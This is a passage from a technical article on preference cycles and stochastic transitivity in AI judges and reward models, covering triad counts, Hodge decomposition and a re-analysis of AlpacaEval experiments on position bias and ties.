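In the example the sum is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8, so a mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities. One such mixture is A, B, C with probability 0.6; C, A, B with probability 0.2; and A, C, B and C, B, A with probability 0.1 each. The three probabilities therefore cannot show whether the judge has fixed rewards and finds some pairs difficult, or uses a ranking that changes between choices.

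Si found a similar triple in human choices between snacks. As a group, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Differences in taste between people can produce these numbers even if nobody finds any comparison difficult. Si found that such differences alone explained the failures of strong stochastic transitivity well, both in this experiment and in one on judging the similarity of images.

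A mixture of orderings can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a hypothetical professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings equally often, so she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She has a clear ranking every day, but her majority preferences form a cycle, as in the voting paradox. Another professor chooses the first place over the second, the second over the third, and the first over the third with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. He has no majority cycle, but he cannot be choosing by distance or by any other mixture of rankings. He chooses the third place over the first with probability 0.3,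 and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 is 2.1, while a mixture of rankings can give a sum of at most 2.

The table applies each condition to these cases and to some from earlier sections.

| p(AB), p(BC), p(AC) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Product rule | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.93 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.61, 0.61, 0.74 (constant position effect) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
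| 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.56 (position effect on one pair) | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.20 (quality for large gaps, length for small ones) | no | no | no | no | no |

Researchers who study human decisions have disagreed over whether to test weak stochastic transitivity or the triangle inequality. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky showed participants every pair from a set of five gambles, 20 times each. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it most of the time, then tested weak stochastic transitivity. His paper became the best-known evidence that people's preferences can be intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined his data, along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that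 violations of the triangle inequality were no more common than chance would produce. A companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of individual transitive preferences.

That advice makes sense for someone asking whether a person has a consistent ranking at each moment. But a reward model has to represent the judge's verdicts with one fixed number per answer, which requires at least weak stochastic transitivity. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3, and A to C with probability 1/3, no such numbers can give the right winner for all three pairs, however sensible each verdict is.

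Wasson and colleagues tested both conditions by asking five language models which of two moral violations was worse. They used seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity, in both presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 sets, and a mixture of orderings fitted 13 sets. The model followed one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only 8 sets. However, the models were not judging answers to a prompt. Each set also used a single presentation order, so position bias may explain some of the failures. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the triples that violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases.

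### One reward per prompt or one score per system

For a reward model, these conditions apply to answers to the same prompt. The labels never compare answers to different prompts, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would not change any prediction. More generally, Cattelan notes that two sets of comparisons cannot share a scale unless they have at least one object in common. These labels therefore cannot show whether a good proof deserves a higher reward than a good poem.

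A dataset with only two answers per prompt cannot violate any of the conditions within a prompt, because any probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward difference. To test for a latent reward, an experimenter needs at least three answers to the same prompt and a swap-averaged preference for each pair.

Leaderboards rest on a different assumption, that each system has one score across all prompts. This can fail even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly on every prompt. Suppose the reward for system A's answers exceeds that for B's, and B's exceeds C's, by 1 on half of the prompts and by 3 on the other half. Averaged over all prompts, A beats B with probability 0.84, and B beats C with the same probability. The product rule then predicts 0.97 for A over C, but the actual average is 0.94. If the systems rank differently on different prompts, the averages can even form a cycle.

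System scores can also fit well when individual prompts do not share a ranking. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all severity levels and both orders. For four of the five models, the averages satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and fitted a mixture of orderings. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the ranking from the averages did not match that of any individual set.

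## How preference cycles are counted

If a judge's preferences among the answers to one prompt contain even one cycle, no reward can give the higher score to the answer the judge prefers in every pair. Published rates of such inconsistency range from under 1% to 83%, partly because some papers count groups of three answers and others count prompts or individual answers.

All these measures treat the verdicts on one prompt as a directed graph. Each answer is a point, and an arrow runs from the winner of each pair to the loser. If the judge has compared every pair and declared no ties, mathematicians call the graph a tournament. The verdicts fit a ranking if and only if no path along the arrows leads from an answer back to itself.

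### Counting intransitive triads

The most common measure is the share of triads that are intransitive. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) traces the measurement of inconsistency back to a 1940 paper by Kendall and Babington Smith. Their formula needs only the number of answers, n, and the number of wins of each answer, w_i:

intransitive triads = C(n, 3) − Σ C(w_i, 2).

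Here C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6 is the total number of triads, and C(w, 2) = w(w − 1) / 2 is the number of pairs that w answers can form. Exactly one answer beats both others in a transitive triad, and no answer does in an intransitive triad. An answer with w wins beats both others in C(w, 2) triads, so the sum counts every transitive triad once.

If five answers have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, they beat both other answers in 3, 3, 1, 0 and 0 triads respectively. That makes 7 of the 10 triads transitive and leaves 3 intransitive. One judge with these totals prefers A to B, C and D; B to C, D and E; C to D and E; D to E; and E to A. Nine of the ten verdicts agree with the ranking A, B, C, D, E. The exception, E over A, creates all three cycles because A beats B, C and D, and each of them beats E.

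A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would make 25% of triads intransitive on average, since two of the eight equally likely patterns of winners are cycles. This average is the same for any number of answers, because expected values add up even when triads share pairs. The judge in the example, at 30%, does slightly worse than a coin, although reversing one verdict would remove every cycle.

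A share far below 25% is still weak evidence of consistency. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) discusses a model in which the better contestant wins every match with the same probability p. The expected share of intransitive triads is then p(1 − p), which is 9% for p = 0.9, even though the contestants have a clear ranking and every cycle is due to chance.

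Some papers divide the count by the largest number of intransitive triads that n answers allow, which is (n³ − n) / 24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n) / 24 if n is even. One minus this ratio is the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Five answers allow 5 intransitive triads, so the judge in the example scores 0.4. The coefficient is hard to compare across different numbers of answers, because a judge that picks by coin flip averages 0.5 with five answers but only 0.09 with 30.

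Counting triads also detects longer cycles if every pair has a winner. The earlier argument for a cycle of four extends to any length. If A beats B and B beats C in the cycle, then either C beats A, which completes an intransitive triad, or A beats C, and dropping B leaves a cycle one step shorter.

The argument depends on there being a winner between A and C, so it can fail when that pair is tied or missing. Ties also invalidate the formula. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that with four answers, at most two triads can be inconsistent if there are no ties, but all four can be if ties are allowed.

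Missing pairs don't bias the share of intransitive triads if the experimenter chooses which pairs to compare at random and uses only complete triads, those in which all three pairs were compared. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small language models which of two people should have priority for housing or emergency care. The models compared 40% of the pairs in sets of 325 to 698 cases, so about 6% of the triads were complete. The share of intransitive triads stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew, but fell in a Bradley–Terry simulation. However, Pokharel and colleagues varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same pool, which leaves the expected share unchanged for any judge.

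### Counting prompts with a cycle

Another measure is the share of prompts with at least one intransitive triad. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports both measures for four older judges that compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles. Eight summaries form 56 triads, so one intransitive triad is only 1.8% of an article's triads, but it is enough to count the whole article as inconsistent. The table shows the results for verdicts on coherence.

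| Judge | Intransitive triads | Articles with at least one | Highest share in one article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

Mistral-Small-3.1 has almost twice as many intransitive triads as Qwen-2.5-72B, but both judges have them in the same number of articles. One article accounts for 17 of Mistral-Small-3.1's triads, about a quarter of its total. On factual consistency, Mistral-Small-3.1 has fewer intransitive triads than on coherence (3.6%) but more articles with at least one (63.3%).

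The share of prompts with a cycle depends heavily on the number of answers. With three answers there is only one triad, so this share equals the share of triads that are intransitive. If 1% of triads were intransitive and they occurred independently, 43% of prompts with eight answers would contain at least one. A paper that reports only the share of prompts with a cycle therefore has to state how many answers each prompt had.

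Position bias may have caused some of the cycles that Gupta and Kumar found. Each judge compared each pair three times, so it cannot have seen the two orders equally often.

### Answers in a cycle and verdicts to reverse

A third measure is the share of answers that lie in some cycle. It uses strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which you can get from any answer to any other by following the arrows. An answer outside every cycle forms a component by itself.

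In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, with seven answers per instruction. They showed the judge each pair in both orders. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, an average of 67.96% of answers across five datasets lay in a cyclic component. With a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share reached 83% on one dataset. The share can be this high even when most triads are transitive, because a few verdicts can connect many answers. Some of the cycles also pass through ties, because Yu and colleagues drew arrows in both directions when the two orders gave different winners.

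The fourth measure is the smallest number of verdicts whose reversal would remove every cycle, or the size of what mathematicians call the minimum feedback arc set. It equals the number of verdicts that disagree with the best-fitting ranking. Finding it becomes very slow for large sets of answers, but a computer can check every possible ranking of eight.

The next table shows the measures for eight answers. The verdicts follow a perfect ranking except for one or two upsets, in which the lower-ranked answer wins.

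| Upsets | Intransitive triads | Answers in a cycle | Fewest reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd beats 1st | 0 of 56 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| 3rd beats 1st | 1 of 56 | 3 of 8 | 1 |
| 8th beats 1st | 6 of 56 | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| 3rd beats 1st and 6th beats 4th | 2 of 56 | 6 of 8 | 2 |

An upset between adjacent answers creates no cycle, because the verdicts then fit a ranking with those two answers swapped. An upset between answers k places apart creates k − 1 intransitive triads and, if k is at least 2, puts k + 1 answers in a cycle. The judge in the third row looks worst by the first two measures, but the judge in the last row needs more reversals to remove its cycles. The last three judges would look equally inconsistent if measured by the share of prompts with a cycle.

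Judges with the same win totals can need different numbers of reversals to remove all cycles. In the earlier example with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, reversing the preference for E over A removes all three intransitive triads. Another judge with the same totals prefers A to B, D and E; B to C, D and E; C to A and D; D to E; and E to C. This judge also has three intransitive triads, but two of them, A–B–C and C–D–E, have no pair in common, so at least two reversals are needed. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, make the related criticism that triad counts need not rise as preferences move further from a transitive pattern.

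Removing cycles does not necessarily make a ranking more accurate. Gupta and Kumar ranked the eight summarisation systems by wins and by fewest reversals, then compared both rankings with human scores for coherence. They measured agreement as the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Ranking by fewest reversals raised agreement from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama-3.1-70B, lowered it from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini, and did not change it for the other two judges. They conclude that the cycles are sparse noise, not a systematic bias. However, each change comes from only one of the 28 system pairs, which is too little evidence to support that conclusion.

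### Measuring the strength of a cycle

None of these counts depends on how strong the preferences are. A cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability 0.51 counts as much as one with probabilities of 0.99. Soft measures use the probabilities instead, and one of them appears in the AlpacaEval experiment in the next section.

One soft measure is the probability that single verdicts on the three pairs form a cycle:

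p(AB) p(BC) p(CA) + p(BA) p(CB) p(AC).

This value is 0.25 for the weak cycle and 0.97 for the strong one. It is also 0.25 for three equally good answers, so a moderate value may only mean that the answers are close in quality.

The log-odds gap from the previous section avoids this problem. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero under the Bradley–Terry model, to 0.12 for the weak cycle and to 13.8 for the strong one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes the same sum in a training loss to discourage cyclic preferences.

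In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) extended this idea to any number of answers. Their method, the Hodge decomposition, splits the log-odds into a reward part, where each value is the difference between two answers' rewards, and a cyclic part, where each answer's values against all the others sum to zero. If the judge has compared every pair, an answer's reward is the sum of its log-odds against the other answers, divided by the total number of answers.

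The previous section used preferences of 0.9 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C. Their log-odds give rewards of 1.01 for A, −0.60 for B and −0.42 for C. The table lists the pairs in order around the loop, so the last row shows C over A rather than A over C.

| Pair | Probability | Log-odds | Reward part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.61 | 0.59 |
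| B over C | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.18 | 0.59 |
| C over A | 0.30 | −0.85 | −1.43 | 0.59 |

With three answers, the cyclic part is the loop sum, here 1.76, divided equally among the pairs. The majority preferences rank A first, B second and C third, so every count of cycles is zero. But the cyclic part is large enough that C gets a higher reward than B, even though the judge prefers B to C. B's reward is lower mainly because B loses so heavily to A.

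These rewards can differ from those of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the probabilities. That model would score B and C equally, because each has 0.7 expected wins.

The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the log-odds, so analysts can report the cyclic part as a share of the total. In the example, the cyclic part is 1.03 of 5.71, or 18%. With three answers, a majority cycle has a cyclic share of at least one third. But the share can approach two thirds without a cycle, for example if A beats B as strongly as B beats C, while A only narrowly beats C.

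The absolute size of the cyclic values matters too. The weak cycle with probabilities of 0.51 has a cyclic share of 100%, because all three rewards are zero, but its cyclic values are only 0.04 each. A reward model that treated the three answers as equal would predict 0.50 for each pair, very close to the judge's 0.51. A cycle with probabilities of 0.99 has the same cyclic share, but 0.50 would be far from the judge's preferences.

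Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses the absolute size to estimate how much the average log loss rises when the best Bradley–Terry probabilities replace the true ones. When preferences are close to one half, the increase is about one eighth of the mean squared cyclic value. This rule overestimates the increase in the example, giving 0.043 instead of 0.028, because a preference of 0.9 is far from one half. The increase can't be estimated from a count of cycles, which is zero in this example.

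Xing also measured the cyclic part in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Across 32 models and about 15,000 votes, the cyclic share was 4.2%, versus an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score per model explained every preference. One score per model therefore fitted these votes imperfectly but lost little information. Because the votes combine many people and prompts, they do not show whether any one person had cyclic preferences.

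The simulations are necessary because noise in the estimated log-odds falls largely into the cyclic part. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) points out that n answers have n(n − 1) / 2 pairwise values, but their rewards allow only n − 1 independent differences. Eight answers have 28 pairwise values and 7 independent differences. If the answers were equally good and every log-odds estimate had independent noise of the same size, the cyclic share would average about 75%. A large cyclic share from a few verdicts per pair may therefore be mostly noise.

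If some pairs are missing, the decomposition has a third part, for inconsistency in loops that cannot be traced to any set of complete triads. Jiang and colleagues give an example of a six-item cycle in which every complete triad is consistent. They suggest that when most of the inconsistency is within triads, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the order of items far apart in the ranking may still be reliable.

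## Cycles that remain after the order swap in the AlpacaEval experiment

Averaging over both orders removes most preference cycles, but a few remain. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges of answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They report that GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. These figures include triads with near-ties, so most of the cases are not cycles. The rate for cycles alone is between 0.2% and 3% for both judges.

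### The experiment and its two measures

AlpacaEval normally ranks systems by their win rate against one fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. If the judge's preferences are inconsistent, a different baseline could produce a different ranking. Xu and colleagues therefore had the judge compare the answers of 20 systems with one another. The prompt labelled the first answer "m" and the second "M", and the judge replied with one of these labels. For each comparison, they called the judge twice in each order at temperature zero, read the probabilities of the two labels and averaged the four results.

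The first measure is a hard rate, the percentage of instructions on which the preferences among three systems' answers fit no ranking. An averaged preference above 0.525 counts as a win, one below 0.475 as a loss, and anything between as a tie. With three pairs and three possible results for each, there are 27 patterns. Thirteen fit a ranking, some with tied places, and the other 14 count as non-transitive. Only two of those 14 are cycles, and the other 12 each contain at least one tie, as when A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C.

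Two of the 14 patterns listed in the appendix are transitive, including the ranking of B above A above C. These look like misprints, because the reported rates without ties would be much higher if the analysis had counted that ranking as a violation.

The tie rule can make a consistent judge look inconsistent. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.52, B beats C with probability 0.52, and A beats C with probability 0.54. These preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but the rule turns them into two ties and a win, which counts as non-transitive.

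The second measure, the soft deviation, needs no tie rule. For each pair, it predicts the preference from the other two pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, by adding or subtracting their log-odds. It then compares the prediction with the observed preference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The soft deviation is the mean of this divergence over the three pairs. In the earlier example, with preferences of 0.9 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C, the predictions are 0.61, 0.21 and 0.93, and the soft deviation is about 0.06 with natural logarithms.

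The printed formula computes the divergence for each order and then averages the two results, so position bias can increase the result. For example, a judge that rates A, B and C equally but picks the first answer 88% of the time has an averaged preference of exactly one half for every pair. If the experimenter shows every pair in alphabetical order and then in reverse, the printed formula still gives a soft deviation of about 0.07.

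### Results with and without near-ties

Xu and colleagues examined four sets of three systems, chosen by AlpacaEval win rate so that the systems were close in quality in some sets but not in others. The table gives each set's hard rate, then its rate without the tie rule, which counts only cycles.

| Systems (AlpacaEval win rate) | GPT-4-Turbo, hard rate | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, hard rate | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
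|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.99% |
| Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

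One entry differs from the published table, which gives 0.25% for GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles on the second set. The paper's chart shows 8 cycles in 805 instructions, or 0.99%, and its counts add up only with that number.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, inconsistency is most common when all three systems are close in quality. This holds under both counts. The closest set had 23 cycles, compared with 2 in the most spread-out set. When Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on every set of three systems from the 20, both of their measures were again highest when the differences in win rate were smallest.

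The comparison between the two judges is less robust. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is more non-transitive, and its hard rate is about four times as high across the four sets. But GPT-3.5-Turbo produced 48 cycles in total and GPT-4-Turbo produced 43, and on the closest set GPT-3.5-Turbo produced fewer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's soft deviation was also about twice as high (0.26 to 0.27, against 0.11 to 0.14), though position bias may account for part of that difference.

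GPT-3.5-Turbo's hard rate is not comparable to the 25% of cycles expected from coin flips, even though the numbers are close, because the hard rate also counts violations that involve ties. After averaging, about 60% of its preferences were close to one half, so most of its violations involve ties. On the first set, roughly 27% of its results were wins for the first-named system, 62% were ties and 11% were losses. If each instruction's three results were drawn independently with those shares, the hard rate would be about 57%. GPT-3.5-Turbo is therefore much more consistent than a random judge with the same number of ties, and its rate of actual cycles is far below 25%.

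Strong position bias explains why GPT-3.5-Turbo had so many near-ties. When Xu and colleagues showed each pair in one random order, about 86% of its preferences were very close to 0 or 1. Many of these reversed when the order was swapped, so they averaged to about one half. Such data can violate transitivity even when the preferences reflect a latent reward. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a position effect of 4, the averaged preferences are 0.52 for A over B, 0.52 for B over C and 0.56 for A over C. Under the tie rule, these again count as two ties and a win.

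### Order swap or random placement

Xu and colleagues also compared the order swap with showing each pair once, in a random order. For GPT-4-Turbo, the swap reduced the number of non-transitive instructions by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction for the closest systems. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it increased the number by 4% to 17%. They conclude that the swap helps stronger judges but may hurt weaker ones with more position bias.

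That conclusion depends on counting near-ties. The next table pools the four sets of systems.

| Judge | Hard rate, random order | Hard rate, both orders | Cycles only, random order | Cycles only, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.7% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.8% | 21.9% | 19.4% | 1.5% |

The order swap removed 69% to 95% of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, depending on the set, and 90% to 95% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The reduction was therefore at least as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judge with more position bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo's hard rate rose because the swap turned many decisive but unreliable preferences into near-ties, which often fail to fit a ranking too.

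GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate under random placement was 19.4%, not far below the 25% expected of a judge that always picks the first answer, so position bias alone could have produced most of those cycles.

### When all three verdicts survive the swap

To test whether position bias causes all of the inconsistency, Xu and colleagues separated the instructions into consistent ones, where the judge prefers the same answer in both orders for all three pairs, and ambiguous ones, where at least one preference changes when the order is swapped. GPT-4-Turbo was consistent on 352 of the 805 instructions for the most spread-out set of systems and on 217 for the closest set. GPT-3.5-Turbo was consistent on only 28 to 34, and none of those were non-transitive.

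Across the four sets, GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 178 of 2,081 ambiguous cases (8.6%) and 2 of 1,139 consistent cases (0.2%). The latter two are cycles, since they also appear in the count without the tie rule. Xu and colleagues infer from these two cases that position bias is not the only cause of non-transitivity.

The inference is sound if position bias is additive, because in that case the averaged preferences of a judge with a latent reward cannot form a cycle.

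But two cycles are very little evidence, and they might not be independent. The sets of systems they occur in both include Qwen1.5-72B and Claude 3 Sonnet, so if both cycles come from the same instruction, one unusual preference between those two systems could be part of both.

The higher rate of cycles among ambiguous instructions is also weaker evidence for position bias than it seems. When answers are close in quality, their order can easily change the judge's preference, but any small influence can also create a cycle. The two groups therefore differ both in how close the answers are and in how strongly position affects the verdict.

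Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern using a graded measure. They added up how much GPT-4-Turbo's preference changed between the two orders for each of the three pairs, which gave a number between 0 and 3. The proportion of non-transitive cases rose from 0.05% in the lowest band to 40% in the highest. Part of this increase follows from the tie rule. If a preference changes by 0.95 or more when the order changes, its average must lie between 0.475 and 0.525, so the pair counts as a tie. Two such ties and one clear preference violate transitivity.

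### Checklists, step-by-step reasoning and ties

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, changing the prompt affected cycles more than changing the judge did. They tested six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on the closest set of systems. Some prompts included a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for the instruction. Some asked for a short explanation before the verdict, and two of those also let the judge declare a tie.

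| Prompt | Consistent instructions | Non-transitive, near-ties counted | Non-transitive, without the tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Explanation first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Explanation first, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Explanation first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Explanation first, with checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

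The checklist reduced the hard count by 4 of 805 instructions and left the number of cycles at 23. Xu and colleagues call this a slight improvement, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Asking the judge for an explanation made it change its preference less often when the order changed, but increased the number of cycles from 23 to 47. A prompt that reduces position bias can therefore make the judge's preferences less consistent across pairs. Soumik's finding that reasoning and a rubric reduced reversals does not show that they would also reduce cycles.

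Letting the judge declare ties raised the count computed without the tie rule to 92, or to 139 with a checklist. These counts may include cases that are not cycles, because an average of exactly one half is more likely when the judge can declare a tie.

The other prompts also produced a few non-transitive cases in which every preference survived the order swap. With an explanation and a checklist, 5 of the 268 consistent instructions were non-transitive. When the judge could also declare ties, 10 of 181 were. This is some further evidence that position bias is not the only cause, though the judge compared the same three systems each time.

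### Is the judge's reasoning inherently non-transitive?

Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining inconsistency to the judge's "inherent" reasoning. They suggest that the judge has hidden criteria that conflict when answers are close in quality, making its preferences resemble rock-paper-scissors. They also argue that explanations have their effect because step-by-step reasoning brings out these criteria.

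Unstated criteria could plausibly explain the cycles, because a judge that applies different standards to different pairs can produce a cycle. But none of the experiments measured which criteria the judge used. A checklist also had almost no effect on cycles, though it should have helped if unstated criteria were the main problem.

Random variation could explain some of the results. Even at temperature zero, small differences between calls can push a preference near one half to the other side. Explanations can increase this variation because the label probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1 once the judge has written its reasons, so one call that reaches a different conclusion moves the average of four calls by about 0.25. This would produce more cycles even without a stable conflict between criteria. Xu and colleagues averaged the repeated calls instead of comparing them, so their results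 do not show how many cycles would recur in a new run.

Biases other than position could also contribute to these cycles, but only if their effect depends on which pair is being compared. For example, the judge might favor longer answers only when the two are close in quality, which would fit the finding that cycles are most common among similar systems. This preference would be a stable property of the judge, but it would be misleading to call it reasoning.

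Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo has so few cycles without the tie rule because another bias, towards longer answers or towards one of the labels, gives its averaged preferences a consistent order. A length bias could do this, but a fixed preference for the label "m" could not. The first answer always carries that label, so the order swap cancels the label effect along with the position effect.

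### Rankings of the 20 systems

Although GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on single instructions, Xu and colleagues found none among the 20 systems, which form 1,140 sets of three, after averaging its preferences over all instructions. Averaging can remove cycles that exist on individual instructions, so this result is weak evidence about whether the judge's preferences are transitive on any single one.

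A cycle appeared when each comparison used one randomly chosen call. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B with a win rate of 52%, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus with just over 50%, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B with 51%. With 805 instructions, chance can easily produce differences of this size. Over 50 repetitions, the soft deviation between systems averaged 0.00054, compared with 0.00040 for the full procedure. The full procedure used four calls instead of one, so the improvement does not come from balancing the orders alone.

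Rankings still depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn and ranked the systems by their win rates against it. Only 20% of systems kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average, two rankings gave 61% of systems the same position. For example, GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-3-70B as the baseline (win rates of 68% and 67%), but below it with Claude 3 Opus (68% and 72%).

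If one score per system determined the win rates, every baseline would give the same ranking, so these changes either violate strong stochastic transitivity or result from noise. Noise probably explains many of them, because the standard error of a win rate over 805 instructions can reach 1.8 percentage points, and many systems differ by less than that. Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B and Claude 3 Sonnet all won about 43% of the time against Llama-3-70B, so their order under that baseline means very little.

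Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every system with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results, instead of comparing each system with a fixed baseline. They tested both methods, corrected for answer length, against the human ranking in Chatbot Arena. The recommended method raised the rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%. It also raised Kendall's measure, which depends on how many pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings, from 82.1% to 86.3%. That increase is equivalent to putting 4 more of the 190 pairs in the human order. Correcting for length helped much more, raising Kendall's measure from 63.2% to 82.1% with the fixed baseline.

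Comparing every pair of systems takes many more comparisons as the number of systems grows, so Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that needs fewer. A new system is first compared with a random opponent, then repeatedly with the one whose current score is closest to its own. The twentieth system would need about 5 opponents instead of 19, and the resulting rankings matched the human ranking almost as well as those from the full set of comparisons. In the conference version, Xu and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model "sufficient" for ranking systems, because cycles on single instructions are relatively rare and there were none between systems.

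### Newer judges

Both main judges date from 2023 and are now several generations old. The conference version adds GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, which had a hard rate of 3.35% to 3.98% on the same four sets. Its soft deviation was highest for the closest systems, but its hard rate was not. Xu and colleagues also tested all three judges on 200 prompts from Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult user requests, and found hard rates of 2% to 5% for GPT-4-Turbo, 1% to 5.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 17% to 28% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each percentage point is two prompts, so the small differences between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini mean little.

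Gupta and Kumar found that four judges produced cycles at rates similar to GPT-4-Turbo's, but they did not balance the order in which the judges saw the answers, so the comparison is only partial.

The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested rarely changed their verdicts when the order was swapped, so swapping should create fewer near-ties for them than it did for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their hard rates might be lower for that reason alone. They do not necessarily have fewer cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo produced twice as many cycles when it wrote explanations, even though it became less sensitive to order.

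## Ties created by the swap and the spread of reported rates

Published rates of intransitivity for AI judges range from 0% to about 91%. Part of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count, and part from how they record a pair when swapping the order of the answers changes the winner. If they record a tie, a judge that gives each answer a consistent reward can look intransitive.

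### How the tie rule creates a threshold

In a simple model, a judge has a reward for each answer and a constant position effect b in favour of the first one. At temperature zero it gives the more probable verdict. If the reward for answer i exceeds the reward for answer j by d, the log-odds for i are d + b when i comes first and d − b when it comes second, so i wins in both orders only if d is greater than b. If d is smaller than b, whichever answer comes first wins, so the two verdicts conflict and the tie rule records a tie.

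Suppose A, B and C have rewards 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the position effect b is 1. A beats C because their rewards differ by 1.2, which is more than b. But A ties with B, and B ties with C, because the rewards in each pair differ by only 0.6. Averaging the probabilities ranked all three answers correctly in an earlier example with the same rewards and position effect.

Many tests count this pattern, an intransitive tie, as a violation, because they treat every tie as a sign of equal rewards.

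Preferences with a fixed threshold form a semiorder, a structure that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced in 1956. His example was a row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot tell neighbouring cups apart but can easily tell the first from the last.

Two conditions test whether a set of wins and ties is a semiorder. If A beats B and B beats C, no other answer can tie with both A and C, because A and C are more than two thresholds apart. If A beats B and C beats D, then A must beat D or C must beat B. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that conditions of this kind are sufficient for any finite set. None of the rates below comes from such a test.

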